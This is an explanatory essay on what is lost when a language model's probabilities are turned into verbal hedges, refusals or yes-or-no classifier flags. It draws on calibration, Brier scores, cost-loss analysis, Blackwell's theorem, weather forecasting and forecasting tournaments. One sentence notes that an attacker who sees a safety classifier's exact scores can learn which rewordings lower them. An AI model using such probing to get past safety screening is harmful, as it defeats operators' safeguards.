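# What is lost when a model's uncertainty becomes a verbal hedge or a yes-or-no flag

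## From a model's probability to a word or a flag

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Its uncertainty about an answer is therefore a matter of degree. But people and software usually receive only a word such as "likely", a message declining to answer, or a verdict of "unsafe" from a program that screens text. *Coarsening* means replacing many distinct probabilities or scores with fewer categories, so that different values become indistinguishable. This can do real damage, though it sometimes does none.

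People replaced probabilities with vague words long before computers did. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to evaluate the Bay of Pigs invasion, a plan for Cuban exiles to land in Cuba and try to topple Fidel Castro's government. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Chiefs put the probability of success at about 30 percent among themselves, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said they had expected people to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable odds. The invasion failed, and Gray concluded that his vague wording had enabled a strategic blunder.

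The surviving memorandum is less clear than the anecdote suggests, because a reader had to guess which outcome "a fair chance" described as well as what probability it meant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent it to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, on 3 February 1961. It assessed an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the town of Trinidad, and gave no numerical probability of success. Friedman and colleagues take the 30 percent from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden. In the memorandum's summary, the phrase "a fair chance of ultimate success" comes just after a favourable assessment of the first military phase and a warning that everything would then depend on a popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. An annex also uses "a fair chance", but for holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government.

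The story is still useful because a language model's uncertainty goes through the same stages. The Chiefs held a probability (0.30) and reported a signal ("a fair chance"), the reader understood it as better than even, and a decision followed. With a model, the reader may be another program, and even the initial probability takes some work to identify because several numbers could be called "the model's probability".

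### Four places to look for the number

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for estimating uncertainty into four families: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, internal states, and asking the model to check itself.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a probability given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, even when the model is sure of each token, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.684, or 0.88.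 These are two different "confidences" for the same answer, and neither is strictly the probability that the answer is true. Both also depend on the wording of the prompt.

A model may also split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without any doubt about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If seven answers out of ten mean Paris and three mean Lyon, agreement on Paris is 0.7. The simplest version of their measure, the entropy over meanings, is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61, compared with 0 when all ten agree. The measure can miss a popular misconception that the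 model absorbed in training, because the model may repeat it ten times out of ten.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and a small classifier (a *probe*) can learn to predict something from them. The recipe that Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, follow is about as simple as such things get:

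1. Record the activations at the last token of each question, before the model has written any answer.
2. Average them over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and separately over those it got wrong.
3. Take the direction from the "wrong" average to the "right" one.
4. Score a new question by how far along that direction its activations lie.

Turning a probe's score into a probability takes a further step, such as fitting a curve to past results. A probe also predicts only what its trainers labelled. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained theirs to predict whether a model's repeated answers would differ in meaning, not whether they would be wrong.

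One can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. In an early example, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), models first proposed an answer and then evaluated the probability that it was true. A common variant asks for a guess and a percentage together. The model produces "80" the way it produces any other token, and nothing in the mechanism ties that figure to the other three quantities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes communicating an uncertainty that some other method has estimated from estimating and communicating it in one step. Asking a model for a percentage does the second, so the percentage is already a report, and the first two links of the chain merge into one.

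Which of these measures someone can use depends on their access to the model. A customer who receives only text can count how often repeated answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Token probabilities are available only if the provider exposes them, and reading activations requires access to the model's internals.

The four signals can disagree about the same answer because they measure different things: how probable a string of text is, how often the model repeats itself, how questions with similar activations turned out, and which numeral the model writes when asked. Ghosh and colleagues warn against treating such signals as interchangeable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to text, and add that token probabilities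 are not the ground truth either. For most purposes, the internal probability is best understood as whichever number the system had before something turned it into a word or a verdict. A description of "the model's confidence" is incomplete unless it identifies that number.

### What makes a probability good

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 answers a probability of 0.70 and 140 of them are right, the model is calibrated at that value. Judging calibration takes many similar cases, because a single wrong answer at 0.70 could result from either a poor estimate or bad luck.

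A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding which answers to trust. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to true or harmful cases than to false or harmless ones. A common way to measure discrimination is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher probability, counting ties as half. If the right answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer is higher in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Perfect separation scores 1. The model that always gives 0.6 scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

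The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.60 scores (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

The model that gives 0.6 to everything has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A second calibrated model that is also right 60 percent of the time, but gives half its answers 0.9 and the other half 0.3, has an average of 0.15. Since both models are calibrated and right equally often, the difference comes entirely from the second model's ability to separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Giving all its answers the same label would discard that separation.

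### Many values, one label

Coarsening is a many-to-one mapping. A rule *c* assigns each probability *p* to a category *c*(*p*), and at least two different probabilities share a category. If *c*(0.55) = *c*(0.90) = "likely", a reader cannot recover the probability from the word alone.

Friedman and colleagues describe scales by their number of bins. Whole percentages from 0 to 100 make 101 bins. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence make three, and a bare "we assess" makes two, since it implies only that the claim is more likely true than false. By this standard nearly every report is coarse to some degree, including the uncontroversial rounding of 0.6841 to 68 percent.

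With language models it takes three main forms. The mildest is the *hedge*, any wording that signals uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I think". The user still gets the answer, with a rough sign of how reliable it is. A hedge that names a degree of likelihood, such as "very unlikely", is a *probability word*.

A model can also withhold the answer, either because the answer may be wrong (*abstention*) or because the request is judged harmful or not allowed (*refusal*). Abstention is based on the probability that the answer is false, and refusal on the probability that the request is dangerous, but "I can't help with that" could express either. A user who sees only that sentence can't tell how uncertain the model was or what it was uncertain about.

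Companies also run classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A classifier gives each text a numerical *score*. If the score is at or above the *classifier threshold*, the classifier's output becomes a *flag*, a yes-or-no verdict that omits the score. With a threshold of 0.50, texts scoring 0.51 and 0.99 get the same flag, and texts scoring 0.01 and 0.49 both pass. Developers can also apply a threshold to an uncertainty measure, as Kang and colleagues describe, to make a yes-or-no detector of hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. Often no human sees the flag, and another program receives it and blocks the message.

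### Wrong, rounded or misread

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a model three questions. The model assigns its answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, but the screen shows all three as "likely". If the pharmacist then makes a bad decision, the word "likely" may have had nothing to do with it.

The model's probabilities may themselves be wrong. For example, perhaps only 70 of every 100 answers to which it assigns 0.90 are right. Showing "90%" on the screen would have repeated the error and made it look more authoritative. Finding this fault requires a record of which answers turned out true, and fixing it requires improving the model or correcting its probabilities. Yona and colleagues use the phrase "honest mistakes" for cases where a model is genuinely confident and wrong, and better wording will not remove those. Overconfidence can also enter when the probability is turned into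 words. If the screen describes the answer with a probability of 0.55 as "almost certain", the probability was fine but the hedge overstates it, which is a matter of how models choose their hedges.

A verbal hedge can also lose information by rounding correct probabilities. Suppose a model's probabilities for three answers, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, are calibrated, come up equally often, and are all reported as "likely". A pharmacist who knows exactly which values the word covers can do no better than read it as their average, about 0.72, which is too high for the first answer and too low for the third. Whether this matters depends on the decision. A pharmacist who would act on anything above 0.50 loses nothing, because all three answers qualify. One who needs 0.80 wrongly rejects the third answer, and one who needs 0.60 wrongly relies on the first. An evaluator can detect this loss by comparing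 the original probabilities with the labels, without outcome data or interviews. The average squared difference between each probability and its label's average is the resulting increase in expected Brier score.

The remaining possibility is that the pharmacist misread the word, taking "likely" to mean 0.95 when the designers meant about 0.72. This can happen even without rounding. If 0.70 were the only value that produced "likely", anyone who knew this could recover the exact number, but other readers could still be misled. Recalibrating the model would not fix a misreading, and finding one requires asking readers what they understood.

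These faults can also hide one another. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.90, but answers of that kind are right only 70 percent of the time. A sceptical pharmacist sees "likely", takes it to mean about 0.70, and decides well by accident. If the display shows "90%" instead and the pharmacist takes it at face value, the decision gets worse, because the pharmacist's reading of the vague word had happened to correct the model's overconfidence.

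Gray describes the Bay of Pigs as a case of misreading. We can't tell from one invasion whether 30 percent was a good estimate, since a plan with that chance of success fails seven times in ten. The story also doesn't establish that Kennedy would have called off the landing if he had seen the figure. He might have thought a 30 percent chance of removing Castro was worth taking, depending on how much he valued success and how much harm failure would do.

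## How much decision value rounding removes

A signal's *decision value* is how much better, on average, a decision-maker does with it than without it. Rounding a probability to a vague word can remove all of its decision value for one person and none for another, even if both understand the word perfectly. The amount removed depends on what each person stands to lose by acting needlessly or by failing to act.

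### The break-even probability

Take someone who can either act against a possible problem or leave it alone. The problem might be an error in a model's answer, and acting might mean checking the answer. Call the probability of the problem *p*. Acting needlessly costs *a*, and failing to act when action was needed costs *b*, both measured against what the right choice would have cost. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. The expected cost of not acting is *pb*. Acting is therefore better when

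*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, at which the two choices are equally good. If a needless check has a loss of 1 and a missed error has a loss of 9, the break-even probability is 1/10. It depends only on the ratio of the losses, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change it.

Meteorologists use a version of this rule in which protection costs *C* whether or not a storm comes, and prevents a loss *L* if one does. Needless protection wastes *C*, so *a* = *C*. Failing to protect loses *L*, but protecting would have cost *C* anyway, so the avoidable part is *b* = *L* − *C*. The break-even probability, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is then *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies the same rule to AI answers, with *C* as the cost of human review and *L* as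 the cost of releasing a faulty answer. If an answer has a 0.30 chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile at a cost-loss ratio of 0.20 but not at 0.40.

The simple ratio assumes that protection always works. If a check catches only 80 percent of errors, it prevents an expected loss of 0.8*pL*, and the break-even probability rises to *C*/(0.8*L*).

### Three answers, one word

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer equally often, with calibrated error probabilities of 40, 20 and 5 percent, but all three appear on screen as "likely". An undetected error causes a loss of 100, and checking an answer always reveals any error.

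If a check costs 10, it is worth making when the chance of error is above 10 percent. A user who sees the numbers checks the answers with error chances of 40 and 20 percent, at a cost of 10 each, and accepts those with a 5 percent chance, at an expected cost of 5. The average cost is 25/3, or 8.33 per answer. A user who sees only "likely", and knows exactly which error chances the word covers, faces an average error chance of 21.67 percent, so this user checks every answer and pays 10 each time. Seeing the word instead of the numbers therefore adds 1.67 to the average cost per answer.

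At a price of 30 per check, the user with the numbers checks only the riskiest answers and has an expected cost of (30 + 20 + 5)/3 = 18.33. The user with the word now checks nothing, because the average chance of error, 21.67 percent, is below 30 percent. That user's expected cost is 21.67, so the difference has grown to 3.33. At a price of 50, neither user checks anything, so both have an expected cost of 21.67 and the numbers are worth no more than the word.

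| Cost of a check | Average cost with the numbers | Average cost with "likely" | Extra cost of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.33 | 10.00 | 1.67 |
| 21.67 | 15.56 | 21.67 | 6.11 |
| 30 | 18.33 | 21.67 | 3.33 |
| 50 | 21.67 | 21.67 | 0 |

The extra cost comes entirely from answers that the word leads the user to treat wrongly. Each adds a cost equal to the gap between its error chance and the break-even probability, multiplied by the loss. When a check costs 10, the only wrongly treated answer has an error chance of 5 percent, 5 points below break-even. With a loss of 100, that answer adds a cost of 5, or an average of 1.67 across the three answers.

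Rounding hurts only people whose break-even probability falls within the category's range, here between 5 and 40 percent. Everyone else would treat all three answers alike even if they had the exact figures. The loss is greatest for someone whose break-even probability equals the category's average, because the word gives that person no reason to prefer acting over not acting.

A yes-or-no signal can therefore be as good as a probability if its threshold is exactly the user's break-even point. This works for a single user whose stakes are fixed, but not when people with different stakes receive the same signal. The threshold of a safety classifier has the same problem.

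Even when the word leads to the right action, it can mislead the user about what costs to expect. The user who faces a price of 50 and sees "likely" expects each answer to cost 21.67, when the true expected costs are 40, 20 and 5. This matters to anyone budgeting for individual cases. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) treats the match between anticipated and incurred costs as a separate quality of a forecast, and notes that cost-loss calculations leave it out.

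### Blackwell's theorem

In the example, the word was never more useful than the numbers for choices about checking. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that this holds for every decision.

The theorem concerns *garbling*. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other signal alone, without taking a further look at the truth. Rounding is a garbling, and so is adding random noise. In symbols, let *θ* be the true state of affairs (error or no error), *X* the detailed signal and *Y* the garbled one. Then

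*P*(*y* | *θ*) = Σₓ *M*(*y* | *x*) *P*(*x* | *θ*),

where *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of reporting *y* after seeing *x*, whatever *θ* is. In the case of rounding, every *M*(*y* | *x*) is 0 or 1, since a given probability always gets the same word.

Now let *u*(*d*, *θ*) be the payoff from decision *d* in state *θ*. The best average payoff that an ideal user can get with *X* is

*V*(*X*) = E[ max over *d* of E[*u*(*d*, *θ*) | *X*] ].

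By Blackwell's theorem, *V*(*Y*) ≤ *V*(*X*) for every payoff function and every prior belief about *θ* if and only if *Y* is a garbling of *X*. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a very short proof of the "if" half. Someone who has *X* can garble it to obtain *Y* and then do whatever they would have done with *Y*, so having *X* can't be worse. The "only if" half is much harder to prove.

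*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives a small example of garbling. A test with two possible results points to the true state three times in four. One person sees two independent runs of the test, and another sees only the first. The second person's signal is a garbling of the first's, because the first person could reproduce it by ignoring the second run. If both states were equally probable beforehand, two results in favour of a state raise its probability to 0.9, and two conflicting results leave it at 0.5. Someone who sees only a favourable first result can't tell these two cases apart, and so assigns a probability of 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.5 weighted by how often each case follows that result.

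*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) points out that Blackwell's ordering ranks signals but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. The ordering also leaves many pairs of signals unranked, as *Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2026) stresses, and two verbal scales are usually such a pair. Suppose one scale for the three answers gives the 40 percent error chance its own label and merges 20 with 5, while a rival merges 40 with 20 and keeps 5 separate. When a check costs 10, the average cost is 10 with the first scale and 8.33 with the rival, the same as with the numerical probabilities. When a check costs 30, the average cost is 18.33 with the first scale and 21.67 with the rival. Neither scale is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on who will use it.

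Kim and Obara also work out when one signal guarantees at least a fixed fraction of another's value in every decision. With two possible states and finitely many signals, its highest and lowest probabilities must be at least as extreme as the other signal's. Most verbal scales would fail this condition because they merge the extremes with milder values. On the rival scale above, answers with the riskiest label have an average error chance of 30 percent. Someone with a break-even probability of 35 percent gains nothing from that label but benefits from the numbers, which can be used to identify the answers worth checking. A scale that merged only middling probabilities and gave the highest and lowest their own labels would guarantee everyone some share of the numbers' value.

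None of this proves that people should always receive numbers. The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian user, who knows how often each signal occurs in each state, updates correctly and then picks the best decision. Someone who sees "20%" and panics may do better with "likely". If readers understand a word but misunderstand the number behind it, the word may be more informative in practice, even though it is a garbled version of the number. Whether real users do better with words is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

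The theorem also assumes that reading the signal takes no effort. In the three-answer example with checks at 10, the numbers save 1.67 per answer, so a user would be better off with the word if reading each number took 2 units of attention. The comparison also assumes that nobody else reacts to the signal. An attacker who can see a safety classifier's exact scores can learn which rewordings lower them, and this is harder to learn from a yes-or-no flag. The operator may then benefit from showing less, though keeping the exact score for private use still does the operator no harm.

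Blackwell's theorem implies that rounding a detector's score can't raise a user's expected payoff, but simplifying what the detector measures can. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states, in one of which the user's decision makes no difference. The original instrument is good at recognising that irrelevant state. Merging it with a relevant state before the measurement shifts the instrument's errors to where they do less harm, and the expected payoff rises from 3/8 to 1/2.

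### The loss in Brier score

The Brier score makes it possible to put a size on the loss without asking about anyone's costs. If an event truly has probability *p* and the reader believes *q*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on what the reader believes. The loss from rounding is (*p* − *q*)². When a reader interprets the word as the average probability for its category, as the well-informed pharmacist did, this loss averages out to the variance of the probabilities within the category. For calibrated forecasts, this variance is the whole Brier loss from rounding, and it is 0.0206 for the three answers.

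If the probabilities spread evenly over a category of width *w*, their distances from the average run from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, and the mean of the squared distances is *w*²/12. Suppose that a model's probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a designer divides that range into equal categories:

| Categories | Width | Increase in Brier score | Share of the probabilities' advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
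| 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.0208 | 25% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.0093 | 11% |
| 7 | 1/7 | 0.0017 | 2% |

The last column compares each scale with a single label for everything, which conveys nothing. Because the loss depends on the square of the category width, the first few categories remove nearly all of it. By this measure, seven well-understood words would be almost as good as exact numbers, a much better result for verbal scales than the pharmacist's example suggests. Real probabilities aren't spread evenly, but forecasting tournaments measure the loss directly.

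Readers may also take a word to mean the middle of its range when the actual average lies elsewhere. The loss is then the within-category variance plus the squared gap between the average and the midpoint. Suppose "likely" covers everything from 0.50 to 1, but most of the answers it describes are near the top and their average is 0.90. A reader who assumes 0.75 adds (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225 to the Brier score, which is more than the table's entire loss for two categories. Because this added loss comes from misreading the word, a note explaining that "likely" answers are right 90 percent of the time would remove it without changing the scale.

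The formula holds only for calibrated probabilities. When they are miscalibrated, rounding can improve the score. Suppose a model gives half its answers 0.95 and the other half 0.55, but both halves are right 75 percent of the time. The difference between the two numbers then carries no information about which answers are right. For a user who takes the numbers at face value, replacing both with a label understood as 0.75 lowers the average squared error by 0.04. Blackwell's theorem still holds, because an ideal user would already have known to ignore the difference.

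### A small average can hide a large loss

The Brier table and the three-answer example are consistent, although they seem to show different effects of rounding. The apparent difference comes from whose losses the Brier score includes.

The Brier score is twice the average avoidable cost for a hypothetical crowd of users whose break-even probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with costs expressed as a fraction of each user's potential loss. A user with break-even probability *t* acts if the forecast *q* is above *t*. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with *t* below *q* has acted needlessly and wasted *t*, for a total of *q*²/2 (the integral of *t* from 0 to *q*). If the event does happen, everyone with *t* above *q* has failed to act and bears an avoidable cost of 1 − *t*, for a total of (1 − *q*)²/2. Doubling these totals gives *q*² and (1 − *q*)², the Brier scores for the two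 outcomes. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) credits the meteorologist Allan Murphy with making this link in 1969.

The statistician Mark Schervish proved a general version in 1989. A *proper* score is one on which forecasters expect to do best by stating their true beliefs. Subject to technical conditions, every proper score is a weighted sum of the costs to users with different break-even probabilities:

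*S*(*q*, *y*) = ∫ *S*ₜ(*q*, *y*) *w*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *y* is the outcome, *S*ₜ is the avoidable cost to a user with break-even probability *t*, and *w*(*t*) is the weight the score gives to such users. The Brier score gives every value of *t* the same weight.

In the three-answer example, users with evenly spread break-even probabilities lose an average of 1.03 per answer when they see only the word. Dividing that by the loss of 100 gives 0.0103, and doubling the result gives 0.0206, which is again the within-category variance. But the 65 percent of users with break-even probabilities below 5 percent or above 40 percent lose nothing, and the worst-placed user loses 6.11 per answer, about six times the average.

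The mismatch between rounding's effect on the Brier score and its effect on decisions gets worse with rare dangers. Suppose "very unlikely" covers two equally common kinds of case, one with a 0.1 percent chance of disaster and the other with a 5 percent chance. Merging them raises the Brier score by only 0.0006, which most evaluators would dismiss as negligible. But suppose a disaster costs the user 100 and a precaution that prevents it costs 1. A user who sees the probabilities takes precautions only in the riskier cases, at an average cost of 0.55. A user who sees only "very unlikely" faces an average risk of 2.55 percent and takes precautions every time. This raises the average cost to 1, an increase of more than 80 percent.

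Other scores weight users differently. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, uses the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. If someone rounds 0.004 down to 0 and the event then happens, the score is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real case involving forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score (0.184) than those of Trinity College Dublin (0.193), but an infinite logarithmic score. The paper also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the logarithmic score because it implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". However, people guarding against rare disasters do need to take those differences seriously.

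An evaluator who knows roughly how much each kind of error harms users can choose the weights to match. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that state the probability of completing a task. One of its scores gives the most weight to break-even probabilities around 0.25, so it puts more emphasis on agents that give success a high probability and then fail. Such overconfidence can delay a handover to a human.

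Testing at a single break-even point is the riskiest shortcut, because formulas that look equivalent there can differ elsewhere. Tammet and colleagues simulated two models that each report the probability that an answer is faulty, and compared formulas for combining the reports. When review cost half as much as a fault, four of the formulas had the same cost to four decimal places. When review cost a fifth as much, a formula unsuited to the situation cost 0.182 per answer, when the achievable minimum was 0.165.

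### Probabilities against yes-or-no weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has the longest record of measuring this loss. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy's 1993 statement that ignoring uncertainty generally causes the "largest possible reduction in quality and value".

Forecasters measure the reduction with *relative economic value*, which is how much a forecast saves compared with the best fixed policy, as a fraction of what a perfect forecast would save. The best fixed policy is either always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper given how often the event occurs. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the fixed policy. In the three-answer example with checks at 10, the numbers have a relative value of 0.21, and the word "likely" has a value of 0 because every answer gets it. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts,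 advises users to use the fixed policy when a forecast's value is negative. It found that its *ensemble*, a set of forecasts whose members show how probable an event is, had greater value than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) tested this with Aardvark Weather, an AI model that produces one forecast from raw observations. They added randomness to two of its components so that it produced an ensemble of 49 forecasts. They then compared how well the two versions predicted unusually high or low temperature, wind and pressure, meaning values in the top or bottom tenth for the location. One day ahead, the single forecast was useful only to people with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was useful from 0.01 to 0.89. Ten days ahead, the single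 forecast's peak value had fallen to 0.07, while the ensemble's was still 0.32.

The low end of that range matters most for dangerous weather. According to *GenCast* (2023), a paper on another AI ensemble, people preparing for severe weather typically have cost-loss ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2. Some of them would gain nothing from the kind of single forecast that Almeida and colleagues tested, because a "no" leaves too much doubt for someone who would act on a 2 percent risk. Probabilities don't fully solve this problem. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that AI models struggled to provide value for rain and wind at ratios below 0.01.

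Rounding doesn't explain the whole gap between Aardvark and its ensemble, however, because the extra training also made the ensemble's average forecast 11 percent more accurate. Temperature forecasts at weather stations are a cleaner test, because one day ahead the ensemble's average was no more accurate than the single forecast. The ensemble's peak value was still 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the single forecast. Most of that difference probably comes from reporting a probability instead of a yes or no.

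The ensemble did less well on station wind forecasts. One day ahead, the single forecast of strong winds had value for cost-loss ratios up to 0.28, while the ensemble had value only up to 0.25. This is consistent with Blackwell's result because the single forecast wasn't a rounded version of the ensemble, and the ensemble's wind probabilities weren't perfectly calibrated.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) uses Blackwell's theorem to design forecasts for Indian farmers, who need to know when the continuous monsoon rains will begin. Planting too early, before a dry spell, can kill the crop. A 30 percent chance that early rains are a false start may be too risky for a family that lives entirely off its land, but acceptable to one that also earns a salary. A single yes or no can't suit both, and the forecaster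 doesn't know which family is which. In 2025 an Indian government programme sent probabilities to 38 million farmers. The programme did not compare probabilities with yes-or-no messages, so it shows that probabilistic forecasts are feasible at that scale, but not how much farmers gained from the numbers.

The project also found that a probability can be wrong before anyone rounds it. In one region, a model based only on historical start dates gave a 9 percent chance that the monsoon would begin in the week after 26 June. The model ignored whether the rains had already come. Farmers could see that they hadn't, and including this fact raised the probability to 42 percent. Aitken and colleagues prove that farmers who take forecasts at face value are sure to benefit on average only if the forecasts are calibrated and include what the farmers already know. They also held focus groups to find wording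 that farmers would understand.

Measuring a forecast's value in money can make the more useful forecast look worse. Aitken and colleagues describe a farmer who earns 100 in a normal season and nothing in a drought, or 81 and 16 with insurance. Droughts come one year in ten. The farmer dislikes risk and values an income at its square root. Without a forecast, insurance isn't worth buying, and average income is 90. Suppose a forecaster can identify the one season in five when the risk of drought is 50 percent, and the farmer buys insurance only then. Average income falls slightly, to 89.7, but the farmer's average satisfaction rises from 9 to 9.3, because the worst outcome is no longer zero. A yes-or-no forecast that announced a drought only when the risk exceeded 50 percent would give the same message every season, so the farmer would never insure. Average income would be 0.3 higher than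 with the more detailed forecast, even though the farmer would be less satisfied.

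## What forecasts lose when they are rounded to verbal categories

The main evidence on how much accuracy real forecasters lose by rounding comes from geopolitics. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the winning team, gave numerical probabilities. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, and calculated how accurate they would have been if rounded to coarser categories.

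Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into categories and replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category. With two categories, the equivalent of a bare "we assess", forecasts below 50 percent became 25 and those above became 75. They rounded forecasts of exactly 50 up or down at random. Three categories represented low, moderate and high confidence, and seven represented a list of probability words. They also tested the US Director of National Intelligence's 2015 scale, whose seven categories vary in width. For example, "remote" stops at 5 percent, and "even chance" runs from 45 to 55. Because forecasts about the same event tend to be right or wrong together, they averaged the Brier scores on each question and treated the 380 questions, rather than the 888,328 forecasts, as their sample.

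The table gives the mean percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2 percent of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Original mean score | 2 categories | 3 categories | 7 equal categories | Official 2015 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
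| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The 562 percent figure is an average of percentage changes, one per question, and questions with tiny original scores dominate it. It can't be the rise in the superforecasters' average score, because that would take the average from 0.093 to 0.616, and someone who only ever says 25 or 75 percent can't score worse than 0.5625. Someone who gives an event a 2 percent chance scores 0.0004 if it doesn't happen. Rounding the forecast to 25 percent raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but only 0.062 worse in absolute terms. The superforecasters had many questions like this, since their median score was 0.032. Their loss was real, but the medians give a better idea of its size on a typical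 question.

### Why two categories cost more than expected

The variance formula implies that rounding forecasts to two equal categories should add 0.0208 to the Brier score, or about 14 percent of 0.153. The mean loss was more than twice that.

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts weren't evenly spread. Nineteen percent of them were exactly 0 or 100 percent. Rounding moves each of these by 25 points, which gives a squared difference of 0.0625, three times the formula's average. If the other 81 percent were evenly spread, the expected loss would be 0.029, or 19 percent of the original score. Forecasts of 50 percent also move by 25 points, so any cluster there adds to the loss.

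Averaging percentages accounts for more of it. Suppose one question has an original score of 0.05 and another 0.25, and rounding adds 0.03 to each. The average score rises by 20 percent, from 0.15 to 0.18. But the individual scores rise by 60 and 12 percent, and the mean of those increases is 36 percent.

Friedman and colleagues' findings held when they rounded to the average forecast in each category instead of the midpoint, so using midpoints was not the main problem. With seven equal categories, the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.1 percent, very close to the median loss of 1.2 percent. Rounding to seven well-understood words therefore loses little accuracy on average for ordinary forecasters, but the superforecasters' median loss on the same scale was about nine times as large.

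### Who can use more categories

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories at which rounding caused no statistically detectable loss. That number was 11.3 for the average superforecaster. From their regression, they estimated that it was between three and four for an ordinary forecaster of average skill and age.

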